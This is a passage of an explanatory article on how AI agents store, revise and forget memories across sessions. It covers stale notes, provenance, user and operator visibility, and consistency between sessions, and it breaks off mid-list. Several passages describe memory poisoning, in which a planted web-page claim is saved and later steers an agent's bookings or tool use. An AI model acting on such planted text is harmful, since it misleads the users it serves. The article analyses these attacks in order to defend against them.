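# Seeing and Removing Outdated or Unsafe Memories in AI Agents Across Sessions

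## What is agent memory, and what happens to it between sessions?

Agent memory is information that an AI agent keeps outside its language model and uses again in later conversations or tasks. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model can take actions as well as write answers, for example by searching the web, editing files or booking a hotel. A coding agent may keep notes on how to build a project, and a chatbot may keep facts about its user. Software adds to, merges and rewrites these notes, often in the background. A note that has become false, or that an outsider planted, can still affect what the agent does long after the conversation it came from.

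Agents need such a store because a language model retains nothing by itself. It computes its output from fixed parameters and the text it receives, called the prompt. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as drawing its action a from a distribution π(a | I, o, m), where I is a standing instruction, o is what the agent currently observes, and m is whatever the software has retrieved from an external repository. In this scheme, yesterday's conversation can affect today's action only if m contains something from it.

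A session is one continuous run or conversation of an agent. When it ends, the software discards the working context. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The context window is the text a model can take in at once. Information carries over only if the program saves it in a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model, and loads it again.

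A larger context window doesn't remove the need for memory. It helps an agent recall information within a session, but nothing automatically carries its contents into the next one (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Memory also differs from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. According to Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Remember*, the difference is upkeep, because a memory system has to decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and how to delete. Most problems with outdated and unsafe memories start in that upkeep.

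### From a remark to a later prompt

Suppose an assistant handles travel, messages and deliveries for a user called Alice. In March, while asking about something else, she tells it, "I'm mostly cycling to work these days."

When a message arrives, the software may save it word for word. An input stored as received, such as a user's message, a web page or a tool's output, is called a source record. A model then reads the message and writes down what seems worth keeping, perhaps "Alice cycles to work". That note is a derived memory, as is anything else the system produces from earlier records.

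In the first design of Mem0, a widely used memory service, the extracting model received the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*). A separate background process refreshed the summary from time to time. The summary, itself a derived memory, therefore helped shape the facts the model extracted next.

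Alice said "mostly" and "these days", but the note omits both. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) that found a similar problem. A user made a claim in one session, and the experimenters tested the agent in a fresh one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

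Next, the software computes an embedding of the note, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It stores the embedding in an index for later searches. The embedding is also a derived memory, although no person could read it.

The system also has to reconcile the new note with the memories it already holds. The 2025 version of Mem0 fetched the ten most similar memories, and a model chose one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicted, or do nothing. Mem0 replaced this design in April 2026, and extraction now only adds memories. According to Mem0's Platform migration guide, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both addresses and search has to rank the current one first. Developers can still delete records through a separate call or give them an expiry date.

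The company reports that its score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 91.6 with the new algorithm. The same release changed how search works, so the gain can't be credited to keeping everything. Still, the gain suggests why a vendor might accept a store full of outdated facts.

Consolidation comes later and merges, summarises or rewrites stored records. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, runs it as a background job that takes minutes to a few hours. The job reads a memory store along with 1 to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced by the latest value. It leaves the old store untouched, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it, but the old store still holds whatever the new one dropped.

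ChatGPT has a comparable process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives an example in which the system revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, without anyone having to say it has ended.

Months later, in a new session, Alice asks how early she should leave for a nine o'clock meeting. The software searches the index for memories close in meaning to her question (Mem0 returns ten by default) and adds them to the prompt. One of them is "Alice cycles to work", so the model answers on the assumption that she will cycle. The prompt doesn't include the conversation that produced this memory unless the software has fetched that as well.

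Researchers have studied how agents write and retrieve memories far more than how they forget them or undo the effects of bad ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works by the stages of the memory life cycle they cover. Retrieval appeared in 269, writing in 200, forgetting in 66, and rollback, which here means undoing what a bad record caused, in 27.

### The forms memory takes

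Some memories skip some of these steps. For example, a text file needs no embedding, and a summary may go straight into the next prompt. A memory's form also determines what a change to it looks like.

| Form | What the agent keeps | How it reaches a later prompt | What a change looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable files | Plain-text notes and instructions | The program loads them at the start, or the agent opens them | Someone edits the text |
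| Extracted facts in a vector database | Short statements with embeddings | Search by similarity of meaning | A new record, or new text in an old one |
| Temporal knowledge graph | People, things and dated relations between them | Search over the graph | An end date on the old relation |
| Session summaries | A condensed version of earlier exchanges | The program inserts the summary | A new summary |
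| Learned procedures | Steps, scripts or lessons from past tasks | The agent loads them for a similar task | A revised or withdrawn procedure |

Files are the easiest form of memory to read. Claude Code loads two kinds at the start of each session: CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and "auto memory", which the model writes for itself as it works. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the auto memory, so notes further down remain in the file but aren't included in the opening prompt. Anthropic warns that if two rules in the CLAUDE.md files contradict each other, Claude may follow either one.

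Temporal knowledge graphs keep the most history. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service of the same name, whose graph has three layers, from bottom to top: raw inputs called episodes, entities and the facts that connect them, and summaries of clusters of entities. Each fact has four timestamps. Two mark when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, and two mark when the system recorded it and when it withdrew it. The graph can therefore show that a fact stopped being true in May even if the system recorded the change only in July.

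Summaries save space by leaving out detail. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for developers, notes that the omitted details may no longer be available to the model, and that a mistaken conclusion can remain after its supporting material is gone.

Learned procedures are the furthest from their sources. Luo and colleagues describe a progression from records of whole tasks, to critiques of single tasks, to general rules drawn from many similar tasks. A critique is stored separately from the task it came from, and a general rule may draw on dozens of tasks. Errors in procedures also do more harm. Ding and colleagues consider a poisoned skill far more dangerous than a poisoned fact, because invoking the skill runs tools.

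Some research systems instead write memories into the model's weights or cached internal states. Han and colleagues rate this kind of memory weakest for auditing and deletion because there is no separate record to inspect or remove.

### Stale, unsafe and unwanted

By autumn, Alice's assistant holds three memories that it should no longer act on, each for a different reason.

The first note is "Alice cycles to work". In September she moves further out and starts taking the train, without mentioning it to the assistant. The note is now a stale memory, meaning that it was true when the system wrote it but no longer is. Its wording hasn't changed, so it still matches a question about her commute as closely as before. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, because it can be wrong and still highly relevant.

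The second memory names a booking provider as the "official" one for her company's travel. Alice never said this. The assistant read the claim on a web page while comparing hotels and saved it as a fact. This is an unsafe memory, a stored statement or instruction that leads to harm if the agent relies on it. An extraction error can also produce an unsafe memory, but this is a case of memory poisoning because somebody wrote the page to get the claim stored. Poisoning is hard to catch partly because the agent stores the memory in one session and uses it in a later one, so checking either session alone reveals only half of the attack. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent summarises a manipulated page during routine browsing, retrieves the summary days or weeks later in another session, and lets it influence how it uses a tool.

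The provider note was given more authority than it should have had. AAIF distinguishes between a source (the web page), a memory (the note about the page) and an instruction (something a person with authority approved). Storing a claim should not move it from one category to the next. But in Alice's store, the provider note and her own remark about cycling may both be short sentences that look alike.

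The third memory is her door code, 4821, which she gave the assistant so it could let in a courier. The code is correct, and the assistant has used it only as she wished, but she now asks the assistant to delete it. Her request is the only reason to remove the entry, since checks for false or malicious memories would not flag it.

These cases need different remedies. Deprecation means marking a memory so that it no longer guides behaviour, whether or not the system keeps its text. Supersession is deprecation because a newer value has replaced the old one. Erasure means making the content unrecoverable, which requires much more than hiding it or removing one copy.

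Supersession is the better fit for the commute. When Alice mentions the train, a system like Zep keeps the cycling fact and sets its end date to the day she started taking the train. The assistant can then plan around the train and still answer questions about how she used to travel. The booking provider memory must stop influencing the assistant immediately, though an investigator may want its text and source kept as evidence. The door code must be erased, because adding an end date to "4821" would leave it readable to anyone with access to the database.

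Products don't always offer the kind of forgetting a user wants. ChatGPT's memory page has a "Don't mention this again" option, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information without deleting the original source. That is enough for a user tired of hearing about an old hobby, but not for one who needs a door code erased. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a study of thirteen memory configurations, tests the ability to supersede a memory separately from the ability to purge it. Graphiti, the open-source engine inside Zep, could supersede facts but couldn't purge everything that matches a query. It could only remove an episode by its identifier, which a caller would first have to know.

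### Why changing one record is rarely enough

The obvious repair is to find the bad record and overwrite it. *Uni-Mem* (2026), a memory manager, has an update operation that takes a single record's identifier and replaces that record's text and embedding, and a delete operation that removes a single record.

By September, however, the assistant has derived other memories from the remark about cycling. It has a profile summary saying that Alice lives close to her office, a preference note about leaving her time to change clothes before the first meeting, and a learned procedure for sending her a rain warning at seven on workdays. Overwriting "Alice cycles to work" with "Alice takes the train" changes none of these. A search for memories about cycling could also miss the summary, because it doesn't mention a bicycle.

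Ding and colleagues call this a derivation order. Systems consolidate raw episodes into facts and preferences, and distil successful episodes into skills, so a fault in an early record passes to the records derived from it. One can draw this order as a graph, with an arrow from record r to record s whenever the system used r to write s. The lineage closure of r is r plus every record reachable by following arrows from it. Overwriting r changes only r, so a full correction has to consider the whole closure.

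Considering a descendant does not mean deleting it. The profile summary may draw on forty conversations, only one of which concerned the bicycle, so deleting it would also lose information from the other thirty-nine. For the commute, a person or a system has to judge which descendants are still valid without the old fact. The door code allows less discretion, because it has to be removed from every descendant that contains it or lets a reader reconstruct it. As AAIF notes, deleting a conversation does not fully remove its contents if they remain in a profile, summary, graph or cache.

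Finding the closure requires provenance, the record of where a memory came from and which earlier records the system used to write it. Zep stores links in both directions between its episodes and the facts it extracts from them. These links identify a fact's source but don't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct, according to Zep's *Context Graph overview*. A link would lead from the booking-provider note back to the web page, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe the page. Ding and colleagues model a stored item as eight fields, including its content, its provenance and the authority behind it, and find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

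Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which an agent learned skills over several rounds, each round drawing on what it had done with the earlier skills. Some of the early skills were harmful, and removing only those recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all their descendants, the later skills derived from them, recovered more, but not all of it. This second clean-up relied on an oracle, an idealised procedure that identifies exactly which skills descend from which. A deployed agent can trace those links only if its software recorded them when the skills were learned.

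## Who can see what an agent has stored or changed?

Update visibility means whether anyone can see that an agent's memory has changed, who can see it, and when. For example, a background job might rewrite "Alice cycles to work" as "Alice takes the train". Alice, the operator (the company or developer that runs the assistant), and the assistant in its next session may each be able to see all, some or none of the memory's current text, its previous text, the reason for the change, and its effect on a particular answer.

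As of late 2026, users of the large chatbots can usually read some of the current memory text and little else. Operators can see far more if their memory store keeps old versions. In a later session, the agent can read only the text that the software loads or lets it open.

### What users can read and delete

By default, ChatGPT shows users a summary of its memories, which OpenAI introduced in June 2026 so that they could review what its background process had written. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Users can type corrections into the summary. Some can also switch back to the older "saved memories", a list of separate entries that has a version history on some plans. The article doesn't describe a way to find out why ChatGPT changed an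 entry.

Removing a fact from ChatGPT takes several steps because the copies are separate. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves every mention of the fact in past chats. To remove her door code, Alice would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she gave it. She would then have to check the summary, her other chats, her stored files and any connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

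She could instead choose "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information in the summary but not her past chats. If she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so the code could return.

Claude's memory is easier to read. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes how Claude keeps everything it remembers in a list of short files called topics, each of which users can read, edit or delete. Claude writes to these files during a chat, whereas the older version summarised conversations afterwards.

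In the older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes its contents from memory within 24 hours. In the redesigned version, topics stay when the user deletes the conversation that produced them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Alice could delete the chat about the courier and still have a topic that mentions her door code.

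Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot showed less in an outside audit. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts in June and July 2026. After ordinary conversations full of personal details, neither assistant listed any of them in its visible memory. When the researchers pasted in text with cues such as "remember", Copilot listed 39.8% of the details and Gemini still listed none. Users of both can delete their chats and stored memories. Google, like OpenAI, acknowledges that deletions can take time to propagate, so the researchers waited 48 hours before testing the deletions.

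Coding agents that keep their memory in files, such as Claude Code, let the user read all of the current text. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw also use text files for memory, which the blogger Reece (2026) calls "fairly transparent". Earlier text survives only if the developer keeps the files under version control, and the user can find out why something changed only if somebody wrote down the reason.

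### Memories that nobody asked for

A list of saved memories helps users only if they know it contains something to check. ChatGPT has saved most of its memories without a recognisable request from the user, which means many users may never have had a reason to look at the list.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under the EU's data-protection law and donated to research. The exported data records each use of the tool that writes memories, so the researchers could trace every entry to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 participants. They searched the messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found a memory request in only 84 of them (4%). ChatGPT wrote the other 96% of the entries without a detected command.

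Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share in a different population, users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their histories in February 2026. Among 7,051 memory updates from 766 users, 95.36% followed a message with no detected command. They searched for commands using trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for typing errors.

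The two studies agree closely, but both used keyword searches, so they share that method's errors. A keyword search could miss a request to remember something, such as "From now on, call me Ali", or count the word "remember" in a pasted email as a command. Even if both searches had missed as many requests as they found, the share without a request would still be above 90%.

OpenAI's descriptions of saved memories differ. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The company's main memory article adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself. The donated data fits the second description much better.

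Entries that users didn't request may still be accurate, and users may have noticed them being saved. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, and ChatGPT can display a "Memory updated" notice when it saves something. The donated data doesn't record whether the notice appeared. Zaman and Hoque tried the feature and found that the notice did not appear every time, though they give no count.

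Both studies describe the older saved memories. The newer background process draws on many conversations and may revise a memory when the user isn't chatting, so there is no obvious moment to notify them. It is also harder for outsiders to study. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT's data exports no longer seemed to include memory entries, so researchers can't repeat these counts the same way on the current system.

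### What the visible memory leaves out

Jarin and colleagues tested how much of an assistant's memory its user can see. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes such as a birthplace, a medical condition or a job promotion, and chose rare values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. They revealed these attributes to five assistants over about 13 conversations per person, without asking the assistants to remember anything. Then they deleted the conversations but kept the stored memory.

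To find out what was left, they read the visible memory, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and asked about each attribute by name. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed. The last column is the share in the visible memory plus the gap they report.

| Assistant | Visible memory | General question | Question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
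| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika (a companion chatbot) | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

The visible memory held about 21% of the attributes, while asking about each attribute revealed about 42%, an average gap of 21.2 percentage points. Users could therefore see roughly half of what the assistants could produce. When the conversations included pasted text with "remember" cues, the average gap grew to 25.5 points.

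Claude had no gap in the first test and a gap of 3.6 points in the second. This shows that a visible memory can match what an assistant reveals when questioned, at least for two invented people on free accounts. The audit took place before Anthropic announced the list of topics, so it doesn't test the current design.

The results also show that asking ChatGPT or Claude a general question about what it remembered revealed less than the visible memory did, although this is common advice and OpenAI gives it to ChatGPT users. Specific questions worked better for ChatGPT, but a user will think to ask "Do you remember my door code?" only if she already suspects that the assistant has it.

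The extra answers don't prove that each company keeps a second, hidden list. All five assistants still revealed some attributes after the researchers had deleted both the chats and the memories, so part of the gap may come from deleted chats that were still in the system or from lucky guesses. Either way, users face a similar problem, because the assistant can use information they can't find in their settings.

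### What operators can see

An operator has direct access to the memory store but can see only what it records, which in most memory systems is little besides each memory's content. If an update overwrites "Alice cycles to work" in place, as Uni-Mem's does, the old value is lost unless a separate log has kept it. Recall tests may not reveal such losses. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can still do well on them after consolidation has dropped an exact date or identifier.

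In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers to run their own agents, a memory store is a collection of text documents that developers can read and edit directly, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Every change creates a new version that nobody can edit afterward. The session's event log also records the agent's reads and writes.

Suppose the developer of Alice's assistant wants to know where the "official" booking provider came from. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the developer can look up the version in which the claim first appeared and see which agent and session wrote it. The events just before the write would show the hotel page that the agent had been reading. Anthropic describes a version as "recording a single change and who made it", so the developer has to work out the reason for the change from the surrounding events.

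This kind of investigation has a time limit. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that the service keeps versions for 30 days and only the recent ones for longer. If an agent stores a planted memory, rewrites the entry many times, and first uses it weeks later, the version that introduced the claim could be gone by the time anyone looks.

A version log also creates another copy of everything it records, and these versions stay in the store after a developer deletes the memory. To remove Alice's door code, the developer would have to delete the memory and redact each version that contains the code.

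Organisations that use the ordinary Claude app can see much less. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners can't view or edit a member's memories in the app, and Anthropic doesn't log members' edits, although data exports include memory entries. These limits are reasonable because an employee's memories may be personal, but they also make the employee the main person who could notice a bad entry in everyday use.

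### What the next session can see

When a Managed Agents session begins, the software adds a short description of each memory store to the prompt. The description gives the store's location, whether the agent may write to it, what it contains and any instructions from the developer. The agent can then open the store's files. Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention a list of what has changed since the last session, and developers retrieve old versions through a separate interface.

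In the next session, the model therefore reads "Alice takes the train" with no sign that the note was different last week. This is a problem if earlier sessions acted on the old note. The assistant still sends Alice a rain warning at seven on workdays, and nothing in the new note shows that the warning was set up because she cycled. This can happen even when the session has the new note; whether the update reaches the session is a separate problem.

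The same lack of context makes a planted memory harder to recognize. Anthropic warns that later sessions would read it as trusted memory, and nothing in the note about the booking provider suggests it might be unreliable unless the agent also recorded the source.

It is also hard to find out from the model how it used its memory. If Alice asks why it suggested leaving at 8:15, the model may name a memory, but that explanation is also generated text. It may be correct, but it doesn't measure how the memory affected the earlier answer.

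### How common is poor visibility?

The table shows that the current text in agent memory is visible more often than the discussion above might suggest.

| Viewer | Current text | Previous text | Reason for a change | Effect on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | A partial summary | On some plans | Not documented | Some of the sources used |
| Claude user | Every topic | Not documented | Not documented | Links to past chats it refers to |
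| Developer with memory files | All of it | With version control | If somebody wrote it down | Not shown |
| Managed Agents operator | All of it | Recent versions | Session and author only | Which memories the agent opened |
| Later session of a managed agent | The files it opens | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not measured |

Nobody has done a census of agent products. Jarin and colleagues chose popular assistants that they could test automatically, and Ding and colleagues counted research works, not deployed systems. The systems described here usually provide some readable text, and a complete view is fairly common outside ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Records of previous text are less common and tend to be developer tools. The claim is best supported in the last two columns, where no system provides a full answer.

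### Notices, change lists and source labels

Some users have little idea that there are stored memories to look at. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mostly about ChatGPT. Some believed that memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, or that the model picked out and summarised important points. Many said they didn't know how it worked, and one participant who did AI research had never used the feature.

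These participants wanted the system to ask before creating a memory. They also wanted to control what it inferred about them, edit and delete memories, and limit what it used those memories for. In practice, people may not want to make so many decisions.

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. Participants often found memory a relief because they no longer had to explain their access needs in every chat. But information about a disability also turned up in conversations where it didn't belong. Participants wanted control over where a memory applied, where it came from, how long it lasted and who could access it. They were less keen on a switch for each message, which four of the eight who discussed it declined.

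A notice takes less effort than a switch, because people can ignore it. But if notices are too frequent, people will ignore all of them, including the one about the booking provider. That risk depends on how often the system writes to memory. In Zaman and Hoque's data, ChatGPT made about one memory update every 154 prompts. That average includes people with no recorded memories, so active users would see more. In Dash and colleagues' data, conversations that produced any memories had about one every 11 turns. Neither rate seems too high for a short line of text with an "undo" button, which is roughly what Zaman and Hoque propose.

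Anthropic's Claude shows notices only for memories about sensitive topics, such as health or religion. It saves these only if the user allows it, and a notice appears each time. Older versions of the phone app can't show the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics from them. This is a sound rule for sensitive information, but the user wouldn't have received a notice about the booking provider, which looks like an ordinary fact about work travel.

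Background consolidation may revise dozens of entries at once, so a list of changes at the start of the next session would suit it better. The list could inform both the user and the model. With Managed Agents, a developer could build it by fetching the versions created since the agent last ran. An entry might read "Alice takes the train (previously: cycles to work)", which would give the model a reason to reconsider the rain warning, although the model might not act on it.

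The list shouldn't quote the old text for every change. Quoting the memory about the booking provider would put the attacker's claim back into the prompt, and quoting the door code would repeat the secret Alice wanted deleted. For unsafe or deleted memories, the list should record only that someone removed an entry.

Source labels help users see which memories affected an answer. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists sources such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. The user can often open the source, correct or delete it, or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. The labels also disappear when someone shares the conversation through a link, so a colleague who receives Alice's travel plan that way can't see which memories ChatGPT used.

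Even a complete list would show only which memories the model was given, not which ones it used. Suppose the label under "Leave at 8:15" names the note about the train. The time may have come from the profile summary, in which Alice still lives close to her office. If she checks the note and finds it correct, she may trust an answer based on an outdated memory she never saw.

A better test is to run the same question with and without a memory and compare the answers. This takes extra model calls, and the comparison has to be repeated because answers vary from run to run. The test can also miss a memory's influence when another memory supports the same conclusion. If the profile summary and the note about changing clothes both imply a short commute, removing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged.

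## When does a correction reach other sessions and other agents?

A correction reaches another session only once the memory store can return it and that session reads the store again. Suppose that one morning Alice finally mentions the train:

- At 9:00, on her laptop, she asks the assistant to organise her month. This is session A, and it loads "Alice cycles to work" from the store.
- At 9:05, on her phone, she tells the assistant that she takes the train now. This is session B, and it saves the correction.
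- At 9:10, session A pays for a month of bicycle parking near her office.

The store may not have been able to return the correction yet at 9:10, or session A may never have checked for it. Not checking is usually the bigger problem. In tests, one memory service made new notes searchable in about a second, but a running session can keep using an old note until the session ends.

This happens because an agent's context is append-only, as *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Software adds text to the end and leaves the rest unchanged. Once session A has read the cycling note, the note stays in its context, and the model treats it as current at every later step. The context reflects the change only if something triggers a new read or the software sends the session a message about it.

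### What "read your writes" promises

Database designers faced a similar problem when they began keeping copies of the same data on several servers. A consistency model is a contract between a storage system and the programs that use it, and it specifies which earlier writes a read must reflect. Under a strict model, all the copies behave like a single copy, but the servers have to coordinate, which takes time and can fail when a connection drops.

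Terry, Demers and colleagues (1994), in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, proposed weaker promises for mobile computers that might reach a different server each time. They write DB(S, t) for the set of writes that server S has received by time t. Two of their four guarantees matter most here:

- Read your writes: if a read follows a write W in the same session, and server S answers the read at time t, then DB(S, t) must include W.
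- Monotonic reads: if one read follows another in the same session, the server answering the later read must have every write that determined the earlier answer.

Users of Grapevine, an early mail system, sometimes changed their password and then got an "invalid password" message because the login program had contacted a server that didn't have the new password. The "read your writes" guarantee prevents this. The "monotonic reads" guarantee prevents a new meeting from appearing in a calendar and then vanishing when the calendar refreshes from another server.

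In Alice's case, read your writes guarantees that session B's later reads will reflect its correction about the train. The guarantee doesn't cover session A, because A didn't write the correction. Jepsen's *Read Your Writes*, a reference page for database users, confirms that the guarantee doesn't extend to other processes. Monotonic reads wouldn't help either. It would stop session A from going back to the cycling note after reading about the train, but A hasn't read about the train yet.

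A memory service could extend these guarantees across all of Alice's conversations by treating them as one long session. Terry and colleagues do this for passwords, with a session that lasts as long as the user's account. Any read by A after 9:05 would then have to include B's correction. But A doesn't read from memory at 9:10, because it already has an answer in its context. The paper's definitions don't account for programs keeping copies of what they read, as an agent does in its context.

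### How quickly a shared store catches up

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, divide the consistency problem into two questions: when and in what order an agent's writes become visible to others, and what a reader should do with conflicting or outdated records. They argue that both are harder for agents than for computer chips, because agents rarely declare which memories depend on which, and the conflicts are often about meaning. For example, a reader has to understand both "Alice cycles to work" and "Alice lives 40 kilometres from her office" to see that they conflict.

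The problem also depends on where agents keep their memories. If they share one store, they can overwrite each other's notes. In Khan's *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same record at once under a last-write-wins rule, and updates were silently lost in all 20 trials. If each agent has its own store and synchronises selectively, the copies can become inconsistent.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured how soon a new memory can be found by search in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them work on. They wrote eight facts and searched for each one repeatedly as soon as its write finished. The first search found the fact every time, after a median of 0.83 seconds, which is about how long a search normally takes. MemClaw processes a memory before it confirms the write, so the writer has to wait. In a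 busier test, the median write took 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds.

An earlier version of the test measured a delay of tens of seconds, but most of that was time the searches spent waiting in a queue, because the test wrote all the facts before running any searches.

A note can be in the store and still not reach an agent that searches for it. In a larger test, other agents in the same group found the new fact in 117 of 120 attempts. In the three failures, similar facts ranked higher in the search results.

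Summaries can take longer to update. According to *MemForest* (2026), a write takes effect only when queries can return both the updated evidence and the text a model generates from it. By that standard, Alice's correction isn't complete until her profile summary reflects it too. In products that rewrite memory with a background job, such as Anthropic's Dreams, updating the summary could take minutes or hours.

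#### When old and new versions meet

MemClaw also marks the older of two notes as outdated if they give different values for the same property. This worked in all 90 cases where the store had accepted both notes, usually within about six seconds. Until the older note was marked, a search could return both.

But the store often didn't accept both. A filter that blocks near-duplicates runs before the conflict check, and it rejected 206 of 400 writes. Some of these rejections happened because the test generated too many identical texts. But the filter can also block real corrections, which often look like duplicates. "Alice's office is in Leeds" and "Alice's office is in York" differ by one word. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for conflicts before filtering out near-duplicates.

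A search can also run while an update is half finished. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, tested this in Cognee, a memory service that spreads its data over three databases. They sent about 20 searches a second for a minute at a time, with three or four updates in each minute. When the updates were spaced out, 199 of 12,010 searches (1.66%) returned a mixture of old and new versions, such as a passage placing someone in Seattle next to a fact placing them in San Francisco. This rose to 284 of 12,010 (2.36%) when the updates came in a burst.

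Searching twice and keeping the second answer didn't prevent mixed answers. In 20 controlled runs where a search began just before an update, both answers were mixed every time. Two other methods each handled 24,020 searches without returning a mixed answer. The first uses a lock to keep searches and updates from running at the same time. The second checks a version number before and after each search and discards the result if the number has changed. During bursts, the slowest 5% of searches took about 290 milliseconds longer with the version check than with the lock, but the slowest updates took about 109 milliseconds less.

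These delays are small compared with the seconds or minutes an agent spends generating text, so there is little reason for a memory service to return partly updated answers.

### When a running session keeps the old value

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls what happened to session A stale-generation. An agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still generating, and the first then commits work based on the old value. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user then changes the date to the 21st, but the agent books the flight for the 14th.

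Khan also defines three related failures. An agent may call a tool that was removed after the agent chose it, rely on the output of an operation that the system later undid, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order. Five levels describe how many of the four failures a system rules out, from L0, which allows all of them, to L4, which allows none. L1 rules out stale-generation. Machine-checked proofs show that his detection programs match the definitions exactly.

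Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions in Khan's three test workloads. He designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce extreme results, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems. Seeing the new value changed the agent's decision anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent's role, so a stale value doesn't always matter.

The obvious remedy is to tell the running session about the change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tests several ways to do this. In its opening example, an agent reads that orders over 100 ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still denies free shipping to an order of 60. In the main experiment, agents answered 40 questions about a set of documents. Each agent read a document with an altered fact, and the software corrected the document immediately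 afterwards. The table shows how many questions the agents still answered correctly.

| What the software did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Added an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Made the agent view the exact change | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Replaced or removed the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

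An alert helped mainly when it made the agent reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread the file after an alert, but only 6 of 22 when it didn't. An alert such as "Alice's memory has changed" might therefore do little for session A unless the software also makes the agent reread the note.

Repairing the context worked best and used the fewest tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. But it may cost more than the table suggests. Lyu and colleagues point out that providers can reuse earlier computation when new text is only added to the end of the context, and editing old text would lose some of that saving. The experiment used only local files, and the software could detect only edits made through its own tool. The method also does not revise summaries or plans that the agent has already made from the old text.

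### Fresh memory, old plan

Session A may reread the store at 9:10, find "Alice takes the train", and still pay for the parking because it is working through a to-do list it wrote at 9:01. A new session can make the same mistake by following a list that an earlier session left in the store.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example of this problem. One agent writes a shipping plan based on an order, and the customer then cancels the order. A second agent retrieves the latest versions of the plan and the order status, but nobody has revised the plan since the cancellation, so the agent ships the goods anyway.

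Their definitions compare three versions of each input to an action:

- F is the version that the plan's author used.
- C is the version that the acting agent now holds.
- H is the newest version, held by whichever agent is responsible for that record.

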